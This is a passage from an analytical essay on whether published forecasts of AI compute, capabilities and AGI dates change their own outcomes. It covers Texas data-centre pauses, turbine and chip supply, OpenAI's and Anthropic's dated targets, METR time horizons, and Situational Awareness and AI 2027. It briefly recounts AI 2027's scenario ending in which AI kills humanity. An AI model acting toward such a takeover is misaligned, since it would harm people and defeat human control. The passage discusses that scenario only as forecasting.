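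The delay so far amounts to months. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that when ERCOT first adjusted its timetable, it did not ask to postpone the results of its main connection study, due on 9 April 2027. The state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits in September and resumed normal reviews in mid-November. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that at the start of December ERCOT expected to finish the audit by the 10th. But Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January. A forecast of Texan capacity for the end of 2027 depends heavily on what she does, while one for 2033 depends more on whether her successors keep the moratorium.

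Blocked developers also have other options. The pause may not cover projects that generate all their own power or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Electrical Contractor reports that long waits for transmission were already pushing companies to build their own power plants, which adds to the competition for turbines. A pause on the Texas grid may therefore lengthen the wait for a turbine in Ohio, an effect that adding up each audience's separate reaction would miss.

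The queue can also help bring about what it predicts. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises developers, says that including a project in ERCOT's long-term load forecast influences what the grid companies build. If planners count a speculative project, they may build a line for it, which then makes the area more attractive to the next developer. The same 474 GW gave the governor a reason to stop construction and planners a reason to prepare for it. These effects partly offset each other, so the figure's gross dependence is far larger than its net dependence.

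### Electricity use in 2030

The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use more than twice as much in 2030. Few readers can now raise the 2030 figure, because a fab begun today would contribute little by then and most large turbines ordered today would arrive too late. The exceptions are mainly companies that already have equipment on order and anyone who can finish a power line early.

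Many more people can push data centres' electricity use down. Investors could stop paying for data centres, more states could follow New York and Texas, and engineers could reduce the electricity that each calculation needs (although people may then run more calculations). The IEA's scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 TWh to about 1,700 TWh, depending on how fast people take up AI, how efficient it becomes and how quickly the energy industry removes bottlenecks. This range reflects how much everyone's decisions could matter, so it is an upper bound on the effect that the projection's readers could have. There are arguments but no evidence about how much the projection itself changes those decisions, because utilities and ministries read many such forecasts at once.

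### Suppliers who read demand forecasts

Over longer periods, the limit on supply results from earlier forecasts. TSMC now works with customers on their needs at least two to three years ahead and checks their requests against its own view of the market, according to a transcript of its remarks published on SemiWiki. If the company expects demand for AI to keep growing, it builds fabs, and their chips make the growth possible. Without those fabs, the growth can't happen on schedule, even if demand for chips is high.

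Asked in January 2026 whether demand for AI was real, Wei replied, "I am also very nervous about it", and mentioned the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC was about to invest, Tom's Hardware reported. A company in that position will discount an enthusiastic forecast. The forecast will change the company's beliefs less than the forecaster would like, but each point of change will affect a very large amount of investment.

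Turbine makers have reason to be at least as cautious. According to a Utility Dive column from the Electric Power Research Institute, they expanded for customers in a single sector during the dot-com boom and were left with excess capacity when it collapsed. The episode shows that a false forecast of demand can still make a forecast of supply come true, because the factories were built even though the customers never needed the machines. The institute argues that today's demand comes from more sources and is more durable. Manufacturers seem to agree, at least partly. Jefferies expects world capacity to rise from between 60 and 70 GW a year to 87 GW in 2028, an increase of roughly a quarter to a half. Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is also returning to the American market.

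Forecasts of shortage, such as Micron's and TSMC's, can make the shortage worse at first and eventually end it. Buyers who expect memory or turbines to be scarce may order early, and perhaps order more than they need. The high prices and full order books then encourage suppliers to expand. In February 2026 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast that turbine waits would start to fall by 2027 as new factories opened. But its figures for the average wait rose from almost five years in 2025 to six years in the United States by November 2026, although the two figures may not cover the same markets.

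### Moore's law as a shared timetable

Moore's law is the best-known hardware forecast that may have helped to cause the outcome it predicted. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told Scientific American that "in one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy". He explained that companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He joked that the law was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese chip industry, because once its engineers saw that memory chips had gone from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64 megabits, they could follow the pattern and knew what to build next.

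Competition explains why each company hurried, but a shared timetable also let companies co-ordinate their work. A new generation of chips needs lithography machines that can print finer patterns, new materials, new design software and a fab to use them in, and these come from different companies. A company that is ready two years before the others lacks either customers or the machines it needs. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published technology roadmaps that took Moore's law as their baseline. Each company could aim for the same date because it expected the others to aim for it too. Sarma and colleagues describe how the roadmaps let firms, investors and governments co-ordinate their long-term plans and research spending.

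These companies resembled Palacio-Vera's "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, so more than one timetable might have come true. Perhaps a roadmap that forecast a doubling every three years would have produced that pace. But engineering limited which timetables were possible. Moore first forecast a doubling every year and later changed it to every two years, so the industry's belief in a forecast was not enough to make it come true.

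Moore told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Moore's law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Van Gerven quotes the remark and asks whether the improvement was inevitable anyway. Smaller transistors made chips cheaper and faster, so companies had good reason to pursue them with or without the law. The published roadmaps and Moore's testimony are strong evidence, with dates, that readers used the forecast. They cannot show whether chips would have improved half as fast without it or only slightly more slowly, because there is no chip industry that developed without knowing about the forecast to use as a comparison.

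AI has no equivalent of those roadmaps, though chip designers' orders with TSMC serve some of the same purpose. A supplier has more reason to expand if it expects the others to expand too, because extra processors are of little use without extra memory and power.

### The reading at one, three and seven years

The readings below are for a published forecast that the world's AI computing capacity will grow rapidly. The sizes are judgements, because nobody has measured any of the four factors for these readers.

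| Years ahead | Decisions that can still matter | Net dependence | Gross dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | opening dates, permits, cancellations, who gets the equipment | slightly negative, close to zero | small for the world total, large for some sites |
| Three | completion of fabs already under way, smaller turbines, state moratoriums | uncertain sign, probably small | moderate |
| Seven | numbers of new fabs, turbine factories, power plants and transmission lines | positive, probably large | large |

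The evidence for the one-year reading is the firmest, because it consists of reported lead times and a governor's stated reasons for acting. After three years, a fab begun on the day of the forecast has barely started production, but companies can still speed up earlier projects, and TSMC has said it is bringing some schedules forward. The seven-year reading relies on what suppliers say about their own planning and on the history of Moore's law. Its sign could change if opposition to data centres spread from two states to many, since opponents can learn from a forecast of very rapid growth how much construction there will be to oppose.

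## Capability forecasts and the laboratories' own dated targets

An AI company can't speed up the delivery of gas turbines to power its data centres, but it chooses what to train on the chips it already has. It therefore has more control over next year's AI models than over next year's data centres. When it publishes a date for a new capability, it is partly forecasting its own behaviour. An outside forecaster who extends a trend line can affect the result only by influencing the people who read the forecast.

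Publishing either kind of forecast seems to have had little effect so far on what AI can do. OpenAI was already working toward its target dates when it announced them. Laboratories follow outside measures of progress, but nobody has shown that an outside forecast changed a model.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Investors were probably paying attention, because *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reports that OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation the same day.

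Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the dates "internal goals". In remarks quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he said, "This is currently how we plan and organize," and added that the dates might be quite wrong. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* relays a report that OpenAI refocused its whole research operation around the goal. The statement was therefore mainly a plan, and it is unclear how likely OpenAI thought it was to succeed.

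On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its research intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that people direct and that can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that completes only one three-day task in ten could meet it. The definition also does not limit how much people may help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

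OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, estimated how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So a month after OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents were still failing most of the longer tasks. The improvement is hard to interpret because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, a caveat from OpenAI reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

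Altman's phrase was so loose that OpenAI could declare success without relaxing its definition. The word "intern" had always suggested somebody who needs supervision. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (March 2026) described an autonomous intern that would tackle specific research problems "end-to-end", which sounds more demanding than working under human direction, but that was S5 Labs' wording.

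If OpenAI had set the same goal and kept it secret, most of the work would probably have gone ahead, since the company was already organised around it and its researchers badly wanted the tools. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Publishing the goal may have helped to attract money and recruits, though there is no record of anyone joining or investing because of the date.

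Publication could more easily have affected the declaration. A company that has announced a deadline has a reason to say it met the deadline, and OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself. Readers' expectations could therefore make the forecast "OpenAI will announce a research intern by September" more likely to come true without improving the company's agents.

The goal for March 2028 is harder to satisfy with a loose definition. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes it as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously. Outsiders could at least ask who had the ideas. Infobae reported that in November OpenAI's post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every main idea they named in the company's two latest models, but that some pre-training researchers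 said they had developed ideas in conversation with its coding agent.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a bolder date in a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the White House. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such systems in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies.

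The Redwood Research post found that Anthropic's confidence varied between documents. Amodei wrote in his essay only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The company's formal submission to the White House said that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought the chance was 25% or well over 50%.

This statement is closer to a pure forecast than OpenAI's goal, because it doesn't commit the company to building anything. It also served as an argument for acting on the company's recommendations, since a government has more reason to do so if it expects such systems within two years rather than twenty. The strongest wording appeared in the blog post, the version easiest for the public to find.

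Anthropic gave no test for its prediction, so the Redwood post supplied one. It would count the prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could neither automate AI research almost entirely nor automate most scientific or white-collar work that people can do remotely. The post put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It also inferred that, if Anthropic were right, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person many months. OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is far short of that, although Anthropic's own agents may do better. The post's own forecast for early 2027, that AI would succeed more often than not on a full day's work, looks much closer to OpenAI's result.

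Amodei has since given a later and more conditional date. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability, held "for only a year or two longer". That implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He moved the date but kept the old definition, which is easier for outsiders to notice than a change to the definition under the same date.

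### How a time horizon works

Most outside forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do rely on one chart, which shows the *time horizon* measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and defined the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time.

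METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve that links the chance of success to the human time:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The Redwood author extended the trend and expected a model at the end of 2026 to have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. With those horizons, *β* is about 0.57, and the model should complete 64% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks. The hours measure how long a person would take, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in minutes, and it may also fail at a task that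 takes a person ten minutes.

A horizon is only as good as the tasks near it. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, because a model that strong passes most of them and the halfway point depends on a few of the longest. Suppose that only five tasks were that long. One extra success would raise the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and on the curve above, the difference between 50% and 70% corresponds to task lengths that differ by a factor of nearly three. (The fitted horizon would move less, since the shorter tasks also count.)

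The human times are uncertain too. METR treats the average time people took to complete a task successfully as exact, and uses an estimate for tasks that nobody finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

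Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a line to the easier range may overestimate later progress.

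METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

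### Too low on tests, too high on real work

Outside forecasters have tended to underestimate test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, gives an example from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The forecast for the hard problems was 14% and the score was 33%, though the two figures may not refer to the same set of problems. The Redwood author extrapolated to a three-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, which was also too low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours early that year.

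Naam mainly argues that the same charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Using data from inside the companies, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

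Forecasts of a score and forecasts of a capability can be wrong in opposite directions in the same year. They also depend on their readers in different ways. A company can raise a score by training on similar problems, but if it wants agents to do its research, it has to solve the messy parts as well.

### Benchmarks as targets

The effect of publishing a test is separate from the effect of publishing a forecast about it. Suppose AI would have solved 25% of a set of problems if nobody had published the test, 32% with the test but no forecast, and 33% with both. (The first two figures are invented.) The test then added seven percentage points and the forecast added one. If the forecast was 14%, that one point moved the score further from it, so the forecast's effect is negative on the yardstick. Most complaints that a benchmark has become a target are about the effect of the test, which the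 forecaster did not cause.

Even the test's effect on how companies train their models is hard to establish. The Redwood post considers the argument that companies have not yet seriously optimised for long tasks and will progress quickly once they do. This is plausible, but there is no record yet of a company training specifically to raise its METR horizon. Companies already train their models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically, and METR has relied on similar tasks for the same reason. A model can therefore improve at both without anyone trying to raise its METR horizon.

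There is better evidence that the laboratories compare their progress with an outside measure, though it doesn't show that anyone chose a goal by extending the trend line. OpenAI tracks its progress on an internal version of an index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year from late 2024. Anthropic also has its own version.

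The third route is money. METR's chart is widely known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting it endlessly, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which governments read. But investors can also see the companies' sales, and nobody has separated the chart's influence on investment from the influence of sales.

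A published measure can also help to slow progress. OpenAI has released figures for its models' *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports on a post in which Pachocki said he wants companies to agree on levels that they won't pass until they can monitor AI better. He also forecast that an "avalanche" of basic advances could come as soon as 2027. Companies could use the measure to set limits, and the forecast gives them a reason to do so. If they agree, they could keep the forecast from coming true. Pachocki admitted that the figures also show rivals where OpenAI stands, and some may speed up in response.

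### A few months ahead, and a few years

Readers of a forecast can do little to make AI more capable within a few months, because the models that will be tested are already in training or finished. The perplexity of OpenAI's models improved sharply in 2026, and the company attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. A forecast published that spring came too late to influence most decisions about that research and investment.

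Readers can still affect which models the public sees. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi stresses that companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A company may hold a model back if it is worried about regulators, or release it early if it is worried about a competitor. A forecast of the best public score in three months therefore depends partly on when companies release their models.

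Stopping work on a model has an immediate effect, but it can reduce total computing use by less than it seems to. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing power that the affected training work devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. If an alarming forecast leads a company to restrict one model, most of the chips may likewise move to others.

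Over several years, a forecast's readers can change what companies research, how many people they hire and how much computing power they buy. How much investors matter depends on what drives progress, which is disputed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. A forecast that attracts investors can affect progress considerably if Imas and Garicano are right, but the laboratories' own decisions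 about automation matter more if METR is right. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

### The reading on the yardstick

These are judgements about the effect of publication, given that the tests and the companies' private plans would have existed anyway.

| Forecast | Net dependence | Gross dependence | Evidence |
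|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores a few months ahead | close to zero | small | argument only |
| OpenAI's research intern, 11 months ahead | slightly positive | small for the capability, larger for the declaration | dated record of the plan, argument for the effect of announcing it |
| Anthropic's powerful AI, two years ahead | uncertain sign, small | small to moderate | argument only |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, over two years ahead | probably positive | moderate | argument only |
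| METR's trend extended by several years | probably positive | moderate, perhaps large | dated records that people use the chart, argument for its effect |

The low estimate for the next few months is the most certain, because it follows from how long models take to develop. The positive long-range estimates are based on the assumption that companies and investors respond to forecasts of rapid progress more strongly than people who want to slow that progress do. A binding agreement on perplexity limits could make both of these estimates negative.

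## AGI timelines: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

OpenAI and Anthropic do much of the work that determines whether their own AGI forecasts come true. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo had both left OpenAI before they published two of the most widely read AGI forecasts, so they could affect when AGI arrives only through their readers. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. Some investors acted on Aschenbrenner's essay, but there is little evidence that either forecast has sped up or delayed AGI.

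### Two early dates

Aschenbrenner wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible." Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the abstract of a talk he gave that September, gives the growth rates behind this claim. The computing power used to train AI was growing by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year (about half an order of magnitude), and better algorithms added about as much again, for a combined factor of ten each year and 10,000 in four years. Aschenbrenner expected another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years. Turning chatbots into agents that can work on their own would help. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) includes among its takeaways his claim that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

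Researchers can measure growth in computing power, but comparing models to schoolchildren of different ages is an analogy. The arithmetic can't show that another 10,000-fold increase will bring as large an improvement as the last one. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its programming and then its research, and has superintelligent AI by around the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the developers race ahead and AI kills humanity. In the other, they slow down in time to prevent this.

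AI 2027 notes in a footnote that its authors' median dates were somewhat later than the title suggests. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028. A reader who remembered only the title would therefore have an earlier date in mind than the authors did. Kokotajlo has said, though, that he really thought the timeline was that short. Within months he had moved to a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and by late 2025 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues.

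### Investors

Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on his forecast. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, names its first backers as the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison. The essay's publication can't easily explain their support, because at least two of them reportedly had contact with Aschenbrenner before the essay came out. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023.

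Later investors had time to read the essay first. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a blog post that draws on regulatory filings, dates the fund's first sale to 1 November 2024. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, and an offshore fund another $24 million from two. Few of them have explained why they invested. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, is an exception. He told Goldman that he found the essay "provocative", and he put in his own money and became an adviser to the fund. He is an example, with a date on record, of a reader who acted, but he also praised Aschenbrenner's inside knowledge of AI, which he might have noticed without the essay.

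Other stories are claims about Aschenbrenner's influence on investors. Duncan recalled that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, most investors panicked, but a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." The story is second-hand, from somebody with money in Aschenbrenner's fund, and it concerns his reputation as an investor more than his predicted date for AGI. By 2026, other investors were studying the quarterly filings of Aschenbrenner's fund to find the next big AI trade, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* Some may have copied his trades without caring when AGI would arrive.

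The fund's money brings AGI closer only if it pays for chips, power or researchers that AI companies would otherwise have gone without. The fund mainly bought shares in listed companies. Fortune (2026) reported that its largest holding in early 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it also owned shares in the cloud company CoreWeave and the cryptocurrency miner Cipher Mining. When a fund buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller. The company gains only indirectly, if a higher share price helps it raise money more cheaply. One investor told Goldman that Aschenbrenner preferred listed shares to start-ups because only the most liquid markets would let him profit fully from AGI. That choice also weakened the fund's effect on AGI, because a start-up would have received the money directly.

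The fund also invested privately in Anthropic and in MatX, a chip start-up. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts the Anthropic stake at about $5 billion in November 2026, or about 0.4% of the company at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking. Even if the fund had spent all $1.79 billion it had raised by March 2026 on new equipment, that would have been only about 3% of TSMC's planned investment for that year. Much of the money would probably have gone into AI shares anyway, because many investors who hadn't read the essay *Situational Awareness* also wanted them.

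Money that a forecast attracts can also leave before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. The fund reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply, and the fund's banks demanded more collateral. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, describes how Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet the demands, which pushed prices down further, while rivals who had worked out what he owned bet against him. He compared it to a bank run. The fund lost 67% in a month and sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount of more than 10%.

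The mechanism was the same as in Merton's bank, but the self-fulfilling belief was that the fund would have to sell. Nobody had learned that AGI would not arrive by 2027. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the construction boom Aschenbrenner expected was still going on. Citadel bought the shares, so the companies that issued them did not have to repay anything. The fund's near-collapse therefore probably did little to delay AGI, just as its growth had done little to speed it up. By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with borrowed money.

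### Laboratory staff and officials

People inside the laboratories have far more leverage than an outside investor, but *Situational Awareness* contained little that was new to them. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that the ideas were already "common wisdom" in the leading laboratories. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, said the essay crystallised what many researchers had felt. It was probably widely read in the laboratories but changed beliefs there only slightly. There is no record of a laboratory changing a research plan or budget because of it.

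*Situational Awareness* may have affected recruitment, but the only documented move was away from AI research, when Carl Shulman, a well-known AI forecaster, became the hedge fund's director of research. Ambitious students may have applied to AI companies after reading either forecast, although the companies' salaries and products are also good reasons to apply.

The evidence about officials consists mostly of general statements. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials circulated the essay, and The Straits Times reports that it gained traction in Washington. Neither names an official who changed a decision because of it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Goldman he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read the essay and decide to act, but this was a prediction. Governor Abbott, by contrast, cited the size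 of the Texas queue in the directive that halted new connections.

The action by officials that is easiest to trace concerns the fund's trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sent subpoenas about it to large banks, according to Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*. (An inquiry of this kind doesn't mean that anyone broke the law.)

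Vice-President J.D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who now work as the AI Futures Project, have since published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* and proposals for domestic regulation. They evidently want officials to act, but that doesn't show how their work affects readers.

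### Early dates that attract money

The argument that early timelines speed up AI relies on a feedback loop. A forecaster publishes an early date, and investors and researchers come to expect AGI sooner. They move money and careers into AI, so companies buy more chips and run more experiments. AI then improves faster than it would have, which makes the early date look more credible and attracts more money. The loop stops if any of these steps doesn't happen.

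Sarma and colleagues describe part of this loop in their 2026 study for RAND. They write that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, which may accelerate development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Shared timelines could also help people co-ordinate safety research and regulation. But their only worked example is Moore's law, and AGI has no equivalent of the chip industry's shared roadmaps.

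Their study also contains evidence that expectations can move a long way without either publication. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, both before *Situational Awareness*, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) opens with companies already scrambling for power contracts and transformers, so the construction boom was under way before the essay could have contributed to it.

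The loop also makes it harder to judge timelines by investment. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a robust signal of what the industry believes about near-term progress. But if investors formed that belief by reading timelines, their spending doesn't independently confirm those timelines. Personal ties make this worse, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories that share social networks can make the same mistakes. Such ties can be close. Aschenbrenner held happy hours for OpenAI and Anthropic researchers and married the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

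*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a more hostile version of the argument. *Deep hype* is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague point in the distant future. Ordinary hype is about a product expected soon and leads to disappointment if the product fails. Nobody can check the larger promise now, so the excitement can continue for years. Uncertainty helps sustain it because investors with different hopes can all believe in the same undefined technology. Venture capitalists spread the story because their business is to fund things that don't exist yet. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that, as a result, private companies take over decisions about technology that belong to democratic governments.

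The theory of deep hype explains why people might pay for AGI before anyone can define it, but it fits these two forecasts badly. Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both gave dates near enough that a miss would embarrass their authors. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, and estimated in 2026 that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Aschenbrenner's investors could see how their money had done within two years, although their returns reflected share prices rather than the accuracy of his AGI forecast. Deep hype better describes promises about AGI that have no date or test. It could also apply to dated forecasts if forecasters keep replacing each failed date with a later one without losing readers.

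Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical, and it relies on statements and documents from prominent supporters of AGI. These sources can show what the supporters promised. Showing that the promises caused the investment would also require knowing what investors would have done if AI companies had the same products and sales but didn't talk about AGI.

### Early dates that alarm people

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could instead delay it. Voters and officials would read the forecast, worry more and support restrictions, and companies would then train or release their models more slowly. The delay depends on support for restrictions, because a government that only retrains workers or makes emergency plans may reduce the harm from AGI without changing when it arrives.

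The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the early part of this sequence in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and to threaten jobs ranging from software engineer to nurse. The control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, retraining, a universal basic income and more funding for AI research.

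Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a timeline, taken together, were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ. Reading that AI threatened jobs seems to have raised concern slightly, with the predicted year making hardly any difference.

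UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of three timelines considered separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more credible. If so, an earlier date makes the threat more urgent but less believable, and the two effects can cancel. The result could also be luck. If none of the timelines had any effect and the three comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2030 also don't show that the two dates had different effects.

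This is an experiment, the strongest grade of evidence, but it measured opinions right after people read a short text. A 165-page essay, or months of news coverage, might persuade more people. The participants were also members of the public, and a few legislators or laboratory directors could do far more to slow AI. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that predicting an early date for AGI automatically creates public pressure. The AI Futures Project seems to have expected more public attention to AI than there was. It has called this the biggest error in *AI 2027*, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase.

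Calls to slow down can also reduce investment, which connects the two routes. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* reports that comments by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman in September 2026 fed investors' worries about a slowdown in AI development. AI shares fell heavily in October. According to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, Aschenbrenner's fund had reported a $441 million stake in SharonAI, a small Australian cloud company, at the end of September. SharonAI lost 58% of its value in October. Investors were also worried about debt and about politicians who oppose data centres, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was a response to Amodei and Altman.

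### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

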